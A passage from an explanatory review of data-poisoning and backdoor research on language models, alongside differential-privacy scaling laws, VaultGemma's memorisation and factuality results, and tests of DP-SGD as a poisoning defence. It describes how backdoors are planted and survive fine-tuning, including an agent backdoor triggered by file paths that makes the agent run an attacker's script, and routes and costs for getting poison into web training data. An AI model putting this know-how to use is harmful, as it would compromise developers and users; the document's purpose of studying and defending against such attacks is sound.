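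and less when p is below it. For example, take invented values of C = 2 and a = 1 for a small model, and C = 8 and a = 1.3 for a large one. The curves cross at a poison rate of about 1%. At 5%, perplexity rises by 10% in the small model and 16% in the large one. At 0.1%, it rises by 0.2% in the small model and only 0.1% in the large one. Finding that larger models are more sensitive at high poison rates therefore says little about low ones.

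The models also differed in training tokens per parameter, with about 64 for the smallest, 21 for the one with 774 million parameters, and 31 for the largest. Halder and colleagues found that the values of C and a also drift during training, so part of the trend may come from the length of training.

Their main interest is in why a is not a whole number, since a simple theory predicts a = 2. Consider a model with one parameter, θ, whose error is θ² on clean data and (θ − 1)² on poison. Training on a mixture with poison rate p minimises

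(1 − p) · θ² + p · (θ − 1)²

and the best value is θ = p. The error on clean data has then risen from 0 to p². The damage is so small because the clean optimum lies at the bottom of a valley, where a small step sideways hardly changes the height. Halder and colleagues prove that the same is generally true whenever the error surface is smooth and the clean model has reached such an optimum.

They explain the fractional exponents by rare examples with a large influence, much like Feldman's owls. Suppose training limits the influence of any single example to τ. A low limit discards useful information from rare examples, and a high limit lets poison do more harm. In their simplified regression model, if the numbers of parameters and examples grow in proportion, the total damage is about

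τ^(−q) + p · τ²

without constants, where a higher q means that extreme examples are rarer. The best τ makes the two terms about equal, which leaves damage proportional to p^(q/(q+2)). If there is much more data than parameters, clean examples outweigh the poison in every direction, and the damage is instead proportional to p^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the damage scales as √p when parameters and data grow together and as p when data is plentiful. Reducing the poison rate from 1% to 0.01% then cuts the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, compared with 10,000 in the smooth case. Simulations of the regression model matched both exponents. The connection to language models is much less certain because it relies on several untested assumptions about how their training works. Halder and colleagues also expect the law to change at very low poison rates, so their fitted curves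 may not extend to 0.00016%, the rate at which a backdoor worked in the 13-billion-parameter model.

### What survives later training

Developers train a model further after pretraining before they release it, so an attacker needs the poison to survive that training. Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The language-switching backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data. In one run, poisoning had also made the model switch languages for some phrases that merely resembled the trigger. This side effect disappeared much faster than the backdoor during clean training, which would help an attacker by making the backdoor harder to find by accident.

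Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced attack success almost to zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%, and with Pythia it fell to nearly zero. But this test favours the defender because the new examples directly discouraged the planted behaviour, and a real developer may not know what that behaviour is.

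In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, the same clean instruction tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 40% of the shift it had acquired, and the largest kept 14%. When the poison had no labels such as "User" and "Assistant" to make it look like a conversation, the largest model kept none of the shift.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a more dangerous attack. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker can change the script even after the developer has released the model.

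The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on computers at the AI company Anthropic. Most of the successful poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note describing a software update, that stated the rule as a fact rather than showing the attack happening.

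All three models trained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so the poison count and poison rate were the same at every size. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. The table shows the results after all the clean training.

| Parameters | Success with file path | Success with rare string |
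|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are higher than the risk in a single use because they count a success in any of 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt and 13.1% to about 0.4%. The increase with model size is steep by either measure. The poisoned agents almost never produced the command without the trigger, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

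The later stages of training did little to remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first round of fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through these stages. Larger models may instead have learned the association better in the first place. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because, before fine-tuning, the models did not yet understand the chat format and attack success was low at every size.

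The conflict with Graf and colleagues' results may come from the attackers' different goals. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which is where a planted preference shows up. It includes no examples of how to respond to a backdoor's trigger, so it has less opportunity to correct that behaviour. The form of the poison could matter as much. When Hu and colleagues wrote their poison as sample conversations, which is closer to what Graf and colleagues did, the file-path trigger's success rate in the largest model was only 3.2%. The two studies also used different fine-tuning data, and neither tested the other's attack, so the cause is uncertain.

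The agent attack also needed much more poison than the gibberish attack. A poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. In a single test with the rare string and the largest model, reducing this to 2,500 documents, still ten times the 250 that reliably produced gibberish, lowered the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. Hu and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean text, so their results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for this more complicated behaviour would stay constant as training data grows.

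### Getting the documents into the training data

A small number of poisoned documents is a threat only if an attacker can get them into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) argues that attackers can. Datasets often consist of links to web pages, and an attacker can buy expired domains that a dataset still links to. The paper estimates that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, would have cost about $60.

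Souly and colleagues report an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens through malicious edits, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the poison rate at which the 13-billion-parameter model acquired its backdoor.

Graf and colleagues examined poisoning through comments on ordinary web pages, a route that does not depend on any one site. They searched about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Rather than post on real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages and ran the result through the software that prepared Dolma 3, a newer version of the dataset. The planted text survived extraction on 71.9% of the pages with comments, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived passed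 the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data takes about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. But the comments averaged 38 words, while the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments and more than 6 million attempts. Neither study tested which of the two matters.

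It is also uncertain whether the constant count holds for the largest models in use. The largest model any of these researchers poisoned during pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues note that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than their own 4-billion-parameter model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would train on 20 trillion tokens, 77 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model. The same 250 documents would make up about 0.000002% of its training data.

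## Scaling laws for private training and the VaultGemma model

Most of the models in these poisoning experiments follow a simple scaling rule, under which a developer with more computing power trains a larger model on proportionally more text. That rule doesn't hold under differential privacy, because the noise DP-SGD adds harms large models more and only large batches reduce its effect. Researchers at Google have worked out new rules and used them to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. Their work covers scale and privacy but not poisoning.

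### Why noise changes the usual rules

In training without differential privacy, a developer can trade batch size against the number of steps. Up to a certain batch size, 1,000 steps on batches of 2,000 examples train a model about as well as 2,000 steps on batches of 1,000. DP-SGD adds fresh noise at every step whatever the batch size, so the two runs are no longer equivalent. The run with larger batches adds noise half as often and divides it by a batch size twice as large.

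The noise-batch ratio measures how much noise is left after this division. If the clipping length is 1, it is

σ̄ = σ / B

where σ is the noise multiplier and B the batch size. This is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. Over d coordinates the noise has a length of about σ̄√d, so a model with a billion parameters needs batches ten times as large as one with 10 million to keep that length the same.

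The noise's total length somewhat overstates the problem. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, analyse a single network layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters. For an n × n matrix, the noise has a total length of about σ̄n, but it is spread over all directions, so it can stretch any one input by only about 2σ̄√n. The gradient of a single example acts in one direction, and clipping limits its strength to a fixed value however wide the layer is. A layer four times as wide has 16 times the parameters and 4 times the total noise, but only twice the noise in its strongest direction, and the limit on the gradient is unchanged.

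Doubling the batch size reduces the noise relative to the gradient, but changing the step size doesn't, because it scales both by the same factor. The analysis by Wang and colleagues applies when the noise is larger than the gradient, and it assumes that the gradients in a batch point in mostly the same direction.

The gradient also gets weaker as a model improves. In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021), the noise began to outweigh the gradient as training went on. Raising the batch size from 262,144 to 1,048,576 over 7,500 steps made training more efficient, because smaller batches were enough for the early steps.

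### A worked example

*Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) explains that a larger batch has two opposite effects at a fixed ε. Training uses each example more often, so hiding that example requires a larger σ. But training also divides the noise by the batch size B, which is now larger.

In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, training for 20,000 steps on a million examples, with batches of 5,000 and σ = 1, gives ε = 4.62 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The noise-batch ratio is 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The other entries in the table are estimates for the same ε, δ and number of steps.

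| Batch size | Ratio with 100,000 examples | Ratio with 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.002 (σ = 1) | 0.001 (σ ≈ 0.5) |
| 5,000 | 0.0015 (σ ≈ 7.5) | 0.0002 (σ = 1) |
| 50,000 | 0.0015 (σ ≈ 74) | 0.00015 (σ ≈ 7.5) |

Making the batch a hundred times larger lowers the noise by only a quarter with 100,000 examples, but by a factor of almost seven with a million. The effect of adding data also depends on the batch size. Ten times as many examples cut the noise by half at a batch size of 500 and by a factor of ten at 50,000.

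The privacy loss ε depends mainly on q√T/σ, where σ is the noise multiplier, T is the number of steps and q = B/N is the share of the N training examples in each batch of size B. If σ̄ = σ/B is the noise relative to batch size, this expression equals √T/(σ̄N), which does not depend on B. Once batches are large, only more data, fewer steps or a larger ε can therefore lower σ̄. The formula fails for small batches because σ cannot fall much below 0.5. An example that appears in only ten of 20,000 steps is still exposed in those ten if they have too little noise. For small batches, σ is therefore nearly constant, and doubling the batch size roughly halves σ̄.

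McKenna and colleagues put the boundary between the two ranges at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T), which is about 1,500 for the smaller dataset here and 15,000 for the larger one.

The example keeps the number of steps fixed, so larger batches need more computing power. If the developer instead fixes the number of passes over the data, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that the developer then can't choose the best batch size from the noise per step alone. The total noise over the run and the number of steps also matter.

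### Scaling laws from BERT models

A developer who wants a private model therefore has to divide a computing budget between model size, batch size and number of steps. The total cost, in arithmetic operations, is about

6 × parameters × batch size × tokens per sequence × steps

McKenna and colleagues looked for the best division for any budget, dataset size and ε. They trained BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden words, on sequences of 512 tokens for up to 128,000 steps. The noise-batch ratios ranged from 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001) to 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), with one run without noise for comparison.

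Training every combination with real batches of hundreds of thousands of sequences would have taken far too much compute. The researchers instead used batches of 1,024 for every run and added only as much noise as would have remained after averaging over a larger batch. A run with a small batch and little noise thus stood in for one with a huge batch and ordinary noise. This is reasonable if privacy noise far outweighs the randomness in which examples land in a batch.

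The fitting took four steps:

1. They averaged neighbouring measurements of the loss (the model's error) to smooth each training curve.
2. They adjusted the curves slightly so that loss never rose with more training and never fell with more noise.
3. They extended each curve beyond 128,000 steps with the formula L = E + A/T^α, where E is the loss that remains however long training lasts.
4. They interpolated between the model sizes and noise levels they had tested.

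The method lists every combination of model size, batch size and training steps that fits a given budget. Standard privacy software calculates the noise-batch ratio for each, and the fitted surface gives the expected loss. Replacing the surface with a single formula proved difficult because the loss follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases, which simple power laws fitted badly.

The table shows their predictions with as much computing power as is useful for each dataset. Their loss figures are converted to perplexity here, and the best model size is in brackets.

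| Sequences in the dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 361 (4.6 million) | 101 (19 million) | 37 (17 million) |
| 10 million | 42 (17 million) | 17 (49 million) | 8.6 (70 million) |
| 100 million | 9.6 (130 million) | 5.3 (330 million) | 3.7 (330 million) |
| 1 billion | 3.9 (330 million) | 3.4 (330 million) | 3.4 (330 million) |

Collecting more data can improve a model as much as weakening its privacy guarantee. With 10 million sequences, raising ε from 4 to 64 lowers perplexity from 17 to 5.3, and so does collecting ten times as many sequences at ε = 4. Perplexity in the last row barely changes with ε, but all the computing budgets in that row are close to 10²³ operations, so the plateau may reflect where the search stopped rather than a real limit on performance.

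In the first three rows, the best model has more parameters than there are sequences to protect. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concluded from the dΔ²/N² bound that accuracy requires far more people than parameters, so these models do better than that worst case suggests.

With 10 million training sequences and ε = 4, for example, the best model has 49 million parameters and trains for 11,000 steps on batches of 220,000 sequences, using 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. It processes about 26,000 tokens per parameter. Without privacy, the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would use the same amount of compute to train a model with about 1.8 billion parameters, 36 times as large. The batch size is also close to N√(ε/T), which is about 190,000 for N = 10 million sequences and T = 11,000 steps. In the best configuration, the batch is large enough that increasing it further would help little, and the remaining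 compute goes to parameters and steps.

The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one, and the gap can be much wider. At 10²² operations, the best private model has roughly 100 million parameters, while the best non-private one has roughly 10 billion. A very weak privacy guarantee does not close the gap. At ε = 1,000, which formally gives almost no protection, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaves more like the ratio at ε = 1 than like the ratio without noise.

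Choosing the wrong configuration wastes computing power. McKenna and colleagues compared their recommended configuration with three plausible alternatives for training on 10 million sequences with 10¹⁹ operations. One alternative was a model with 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295, close to what non-private rules suggest, and another was a model with 4.5 million parameters and batches of 283,061, which an expert in private training might choose. The recommended configuration matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computing power, and matched the 335-million-parameter model with less than a hundredth. Many combinations come within 1% of the lowest loss, so a developer can pick the smallest model among them, which takes less computing power to run.

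With a million sequences and ε = 1, more computing power stops helping beyond about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. This limit rises about 140-fold with each tenfold increase in data, to 3.8 × 10¹⁹ for 10 million sequences and 5.2 × 10²¹ for 100 million. A company with a small, sensitive dataset therefore cannot get a good private model just by adding hardware.

The predictions come from experiments in which no model trained on the same sequence twice, but the recommended run for 10 million sequences uses each one about 240 times. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest thinking of N as a number of people who each supply an endless stream of new text. With a fixed collection of documents, the real loss could be higher than predicted.

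The use of small batches as stand-ins for large ones also failed one check. At the same noise-batch ratio, larger real batches should have performed at least as well as smaller ones. But at a ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, batches of 128 reached a loss of 3.59, while batches of 8,192 reached a worse loss of 4.06. The researchers ruled out the learning rate, overfitting and a programming error but found no explanation. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave almost the same results, so the problem may be small at the sizes that matter for private training.

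They also warn that two models with the same ε and δ are not always equally safe. At ε = 8, increasing the batch size beyond the optimum could make a model more vulnerable to membership inference without lowering its loss.

### VaultGemma as a test of the laws

McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-parameter model well might require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has a billion parameters and a much stronger nominal guarantee of ε ≤ 2, but the guarantee covers sequences rather than people. Google trained it on the same data mixture as Gemma 2, its non-private predecessor. The mixture contains 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles.

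Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences. Even with 2,048 chips, the hardware had to process each batch in 64 rounds before updating the model. Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches practical. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in four passes over the data, or 53,000 tokens per parameter. By the usual rule, the same computing power could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters.

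The noise-batch ratio was 0.614/518,000, or about 0.0000012. By the single-layer formula, the noise in a square matrix as wide as VaultGemma's layers could stretch an input by at most about 0.008% of the clipping length. The huge batches had made the noise largely negligible at this scale.

Larger batches would have reduced the noise further. With about 12.7 billion sequences, ε = 2 and 100,000 steps, N√(ε/T) is about 57 million, roughly a hundred times the batch size Google used. VaultGemma was therefore in the range where doubling the batch size nearly halves the noise and extra data helps little, so the bottleneck was computing power.

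The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence for the method, but *VaultGemma* reports that the prediction came from a new fit of the law, not directly from the BERT experiments. For each configuration, the team trained with seven learning rates and fitted a curve to the results to estimate the best one. They also trained separate models for five different lengths of time instead of using intermediate losses from one long run. An accurate forecast of loss is little evidence of how useful the model is.

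On standard tests, VaultGemma scores about as well as GPT-2, a non-private model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, along with the score expected from random guessing.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
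| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 25 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | – | 49.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | about 0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

Of the six tests run on both models, GPT-2 is clearly ahead on three and VaultGemma only on trivia. On the harder science questions, VaultGemma does little better than guessing. Google says VaultGemma matches non-private models from roughly five years earlier, which is fair overall. Gemma 3 1B, which Google calls the non-private counterpart, is far ahead on most tests. Private training does not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 is also a newer design.

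No larger language model pretrained with differential privacy appears to have come out since VaultGemma. In January 2026, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* described it as the first such model with a billion parameters. In June, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still presented it as the proof that differential privacy works at production scale. Most developers who want privacy fine-tune a publicly pretrained model instead.

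### What VaultGemma memorised

In Google's memorisation test, VaultGemma reproduced none of about a million training passages, even when Google counted copies with up to 10% of the tokens wrong. Every non-private Gemma model that Google tested the same way reproduced some text. But Google drew the passages at random, so the test probably included few passages that many websites have copied, which are the ones models memorise most readily.

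Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for text of that kind. They took about 14,500 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Each passage occurs there at least five times, and its first 50 tokens are always followed there by the same text. They gave each model the first 50 tokens and compared its output with the other 50.

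| Model | Exact match | At most 10% of tokens wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion) | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma reproduced about 30% less than Llama 3.2, a model of the same size, so private training seems to have reduced memorisation without preventing it. With five attempts per passage, its exact-match rate rose to 9.8%. Some of these matches may not be memorised, since a capable model can complete predictable text it was not trained on. But in one case VaultGemma completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of random-looking characters that no model could predict.

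This does not break the privacy guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. VaultGemma has almost no chance of reproducing an unguessable string that occurs in a single training sequence. For strings in several sequences, group privacy limits the probability to about 4 in 10 million for five sequences and 0.8% for ten, but gives no limit from 13 onwards. The hash was therefore probably in at least ten training sequences. That number is easy to reach, because Google's mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and Google counted each copy as a separate unit.

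Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the phone number, email or postal address of someone with a common first name. In two cases, a web search confirmed that the details belonged to a real person. The researchers say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation, because they could not check the training data. Two matches in 200 also mean little unless we know how often a model that had never seen the details would produce a match.

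Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* makes the same distinction. If a fact about someone is in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to supply it. So a medical detail in one forum post is well protected, but a phone number at the bottom of every page of a website is not. Google says that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to whom. Developers can rarely tell this from web text.

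### Privacy and false statements

Private training also makes it harder for a model to learn facts. Feldman's theorem implied that a strongly private model cannot learn reliably from a single example. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a privately trained model tends to replace rare facts with false ones rather than leave them out.

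They gave each model the titles of Wikipedia articles and had it write the articles. A second model split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real one. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real articles supported.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion) | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
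| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 even on the science articles. Wikipedia's editors created all of these after 2020, so they were probably in VaultGemma's training data and could not have been in GPT-2's. VaultGemma also scored lower than the non-private Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 on all three sets of articles, and every difference was statistically significant. Neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy, because Gemma 3 has a newer design and Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's training data, has twice as many parameters.

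Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise flattens the model's predictions. In models they fine-tuned with privacy, the probability for each next token was spread over more candidates than in non-private models, which makes wrong answers more likely. Noise also changed the ranking of the candidates, so always choosing the most likely token would not solve the problem. On many science topics, the private model made more false claims even though it had lower perplexity, so a scaling law that accurately predicts loss may not predict this increase in false claims.

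They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to find out how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in every pass over the data, for 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned even facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

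That threshold should not be applied to VaultGemma, which answers some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2. The invented facts made up a small dataset, and the worked example showed that a small dataset needs much more noise per step than a huge one at the same ε. The number of repetitions a fact needs therefore depends on the noise-batch ratio, not on ε alone. Google warns in VaultGemma's model card that the model is not a knowledge base and may state incorrect facts.

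A model also learns a backdoor from repeated examples. VaultGemma's guarantee sets no limit on what 250 poisoned documents could do, but noise might still prevent the model from learning the trigger, as it prevented GPT-2 from learning invented capitals. Neither Google nor the outside researchers who tested VaultGemma poisoned its training data, so their results don't show whether noise would prevent this.

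## Experiments that train privately on poisoned data

VaultGemma's tests did not show whether DP-SGD would stop a model from learning a planted trigger. Several experiments on smaller systems test this directly by training on poisoned data with differential privacy. They cover privacy and robustness, but most do not vary the model's size. Early ones used regressions and small networks. The largest model in such an experiment so far has about three billion parameters, and the researchers only fine-tuned it.

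### Attacks designed for private models

Ma and colleagues, who proved the minimum number of records an attacker must change, also ran experiments attacking private linear and logistic regressions. These models used simpler privacy methods than DP-SGD. Output perturbation trains the model normally, then adds noise to the finished parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the error that training minimises, so each training run produces slightly different parameters.

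The attacker calculates how a small change to one training record would shift the finished model, then moves the record in the direction that lowers the expected cost. The attacker repeats this thousands of times, with fresh noise each time. To choose which k records to change, the attacker lets every record move a little, with a penalty on movement, and picks the k that moved most.

These attacks worked once the attacker could change enough records. In a dataset of 310 orthopaedic patients, the attacker tried to make the model classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. At ε = 0.1, attacks that changed up to 100 records succeeded against both kinds of private training. In a dataset of 1,598 red wines, changing 100 records at ε = 1 raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines.

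The attacks achieved little when the attacker changed only a few records. In one test, on an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to pull the model towards chosen parameters. The attacker's expected cost, which is lower when the attack works better, was 3.43 after changing ten points and 1.20 after changing all 317. The theorem allows a far larger drop for 317 changes, by a factor of about 60 trillion.

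Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may be too weak, or that the bound is loose because it ignores how the model learns. The noise must also explain part of the gap between the attacks' results and the bound, because even if the attacker rewrites the whole dataset, random noise still pushes the model away from the target, and that distance counts against the attacker.

### Is it the clipping or the noise?

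Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD and a variant of it on small models, after finding that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients. They varied the clipping norm and the noise separately, without considering the resulting ε. Some of their settings used a noise multiplier of 0.01, which gives no meaningful privacy.

The targeted attacks added examples that looked normal and had correct labels, but made a retrained model misclassify one chosen input. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and, in brackets, the share of its accuracy the model lost. The clipping length varies between entries, so the last column does not isolate the effect of noise.

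| Attack | No defence | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned record, shopping data | 46.6% | 9.3% (under 10%) | 9.0% (under 10%) |
| One poisoned record, small photographs | 50% | 21% (48%) | 21% (15%) |
| Several poisoned records, shopping data | 100% | over 94% (1%) | 7.1% (75%) |

Clipping provided most of the protection against a single poisoned record. Attacks with several records could still succeed, though clipping raised the average number needed from about 1 to 5. Adding enough noise raised this to 27.5 and made most attacks fail, but it also ruined the model. Hong and colleagues explain that several clipped gradients can still add up to a large push in one direction, and that hiding that push takes much more noise.

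Clipping also failed against a strong attack on overall accuracy. The attacker added 4,320 poisoned pictures to 10,800 clean ones of coats and dresses. Only three of the poisoned pictures were distinct, and one was repeated 3,970 times. Accuracy fell by 18% without a defence and by 22% with a clipping length of 2. When the attacker instead flipped the labels of randomly chosen pictures, a clipping length of 4 cut the loss from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise made the result worse.

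Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, go further and argue that differential privacy itself is not a defence. They chose a test example, added five copies of it with the wrong label to the training data, and trained logistic regressions with objective perturbation. They then scored the model's vulnerability on that example as

V = (private, poisoned loss − ordinary, clean loss) / (ordinary, poisoned loss − ordinary, clean loss)

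The score is 0 if the private model does as well on the example as an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 if it does as badly as an ordinary model trained on poisoned data.

| ε | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Median V, digits | Median V, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 | 1.2 |

By this measure, private models were always worse than undefended ones, and stronger privacy made them even worse. But V also includes the damage that noise does without any poison. Suppose an ordinary model's loss on the example rises from 0.1 to 0.2 under attack, and a private model's rises from 0.60 to 0.65. V is then 5.5, even though the poison raised the private model's loss by only half as much. The results therefore don't contradict those of Ma and colleagues, who compared private models with and without poison. V is the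 relevant measure for a user who only wants the right answer, but a developer worried about a backdoor should care more about what the poison changed.

Oprea and Jagielski also found that noise and poison harm the same examples. Across examples, the correlation between the error caused by poisoning and the private model's accuracy was −0.96 for the artificial data and −0.83 for the digits. This fits Feldman's argument about rare cases. If a prediction depends on only a few training records, either noise or a few bad records can overturn it.

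When they clipped gradients without adding noise, V fell below 1 in 45% to 60% of cases for three of the four clipping lengths they tried. They conclude that private training resists poisoning largely because of robust ingredients such as clipping. The comparison is not quite direct, though, because they trained the noisy models with objective perturbation and the clipped ones with gradient descent.

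Backdoor experiments are more favourable to DP-SGD. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) added a small patch to images from one CIFAR-10 class and labelled them as another class. They then trained only the last layers of a network pretrained on a larger image collection. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended model when half the class was poisoned. With a tenth of the class poisoned, about 500 images, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept attack success at or below 1%, and the model's accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary model. At ε = 1, attack success rose as more of the class was poisoned.

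The noise multiplier, clipping length and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) changed how well DP-SGD worked. Razmi and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies of DP-SGD had conflicting results.

### A backdoor in a model with three billion parameters

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects other risks. Its 2026 version reports what appears to be the first test of DP-SGD against a backdoor in a language model with billions of parameters.

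They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The dataset, SST-2, has 67,349 training sentences, and they tested the model on another 872. To poison a sentence, they inserted the meaningless string "cf" at a random position and gave it the label the attacker wanted. Attack success is the share of test sentences containing "cf" that the model assigns to that label.

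They trained low-rank adapters rather than the whole model. These adapters leave the original parameters fixed and add a small trainable correction to some of the model's matrices. With their chosen rank of 8, the correction to a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix has about 49,000 parameters, compared with 9.4 million in the matrix itself. DP-SGD therefore adds noise to far fewer than three billion numbers.

The table shows averages over five runs. Accuracy is for ordinary test sentences without the trigger.

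| Poisoned sentences | Attack success: no privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 | Accuracy: no privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | about 96% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | about 96% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | about 96% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | about 96% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

Without DP-SGD, the attack almost always succeeded with 67 poisoned sentences. With DP-SGD, the same 67 sentences had no visible effect, as the attack's success rate of 2% to 4% was no higher than the models' ordinary error rates. The defence worked about half the time against 673 poisoned sentences and gave no protection against 3,367. Experimenters who tested only one of these counts could have concluded that DP-SGD defeats backdoors or that it does nothing, depending on which one they chose.

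Training at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, compared with up to 7.6 at ε = 1, and protected almost as well against the attack. At 673 sentences, attack success at the two privacy levels differed by 4.5 percentage points, about as much as the standard error of each figure.

Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a defence with no privacy guarantee, and it did better against heavy poisoning. ONION deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context. Attack success stayed between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poison rate from 0.01% to 5%, while accuracy fell by about two points. ONION removed "cf" from every triggered test sentence, so the number of poisoned sentences the attacker had added no longer mattered. But "cf" is easy for such a filter to catch. A filter might miss the file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents, because that path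 is ordinary text on many computers.

### Why thousands of poisoned sentences get through

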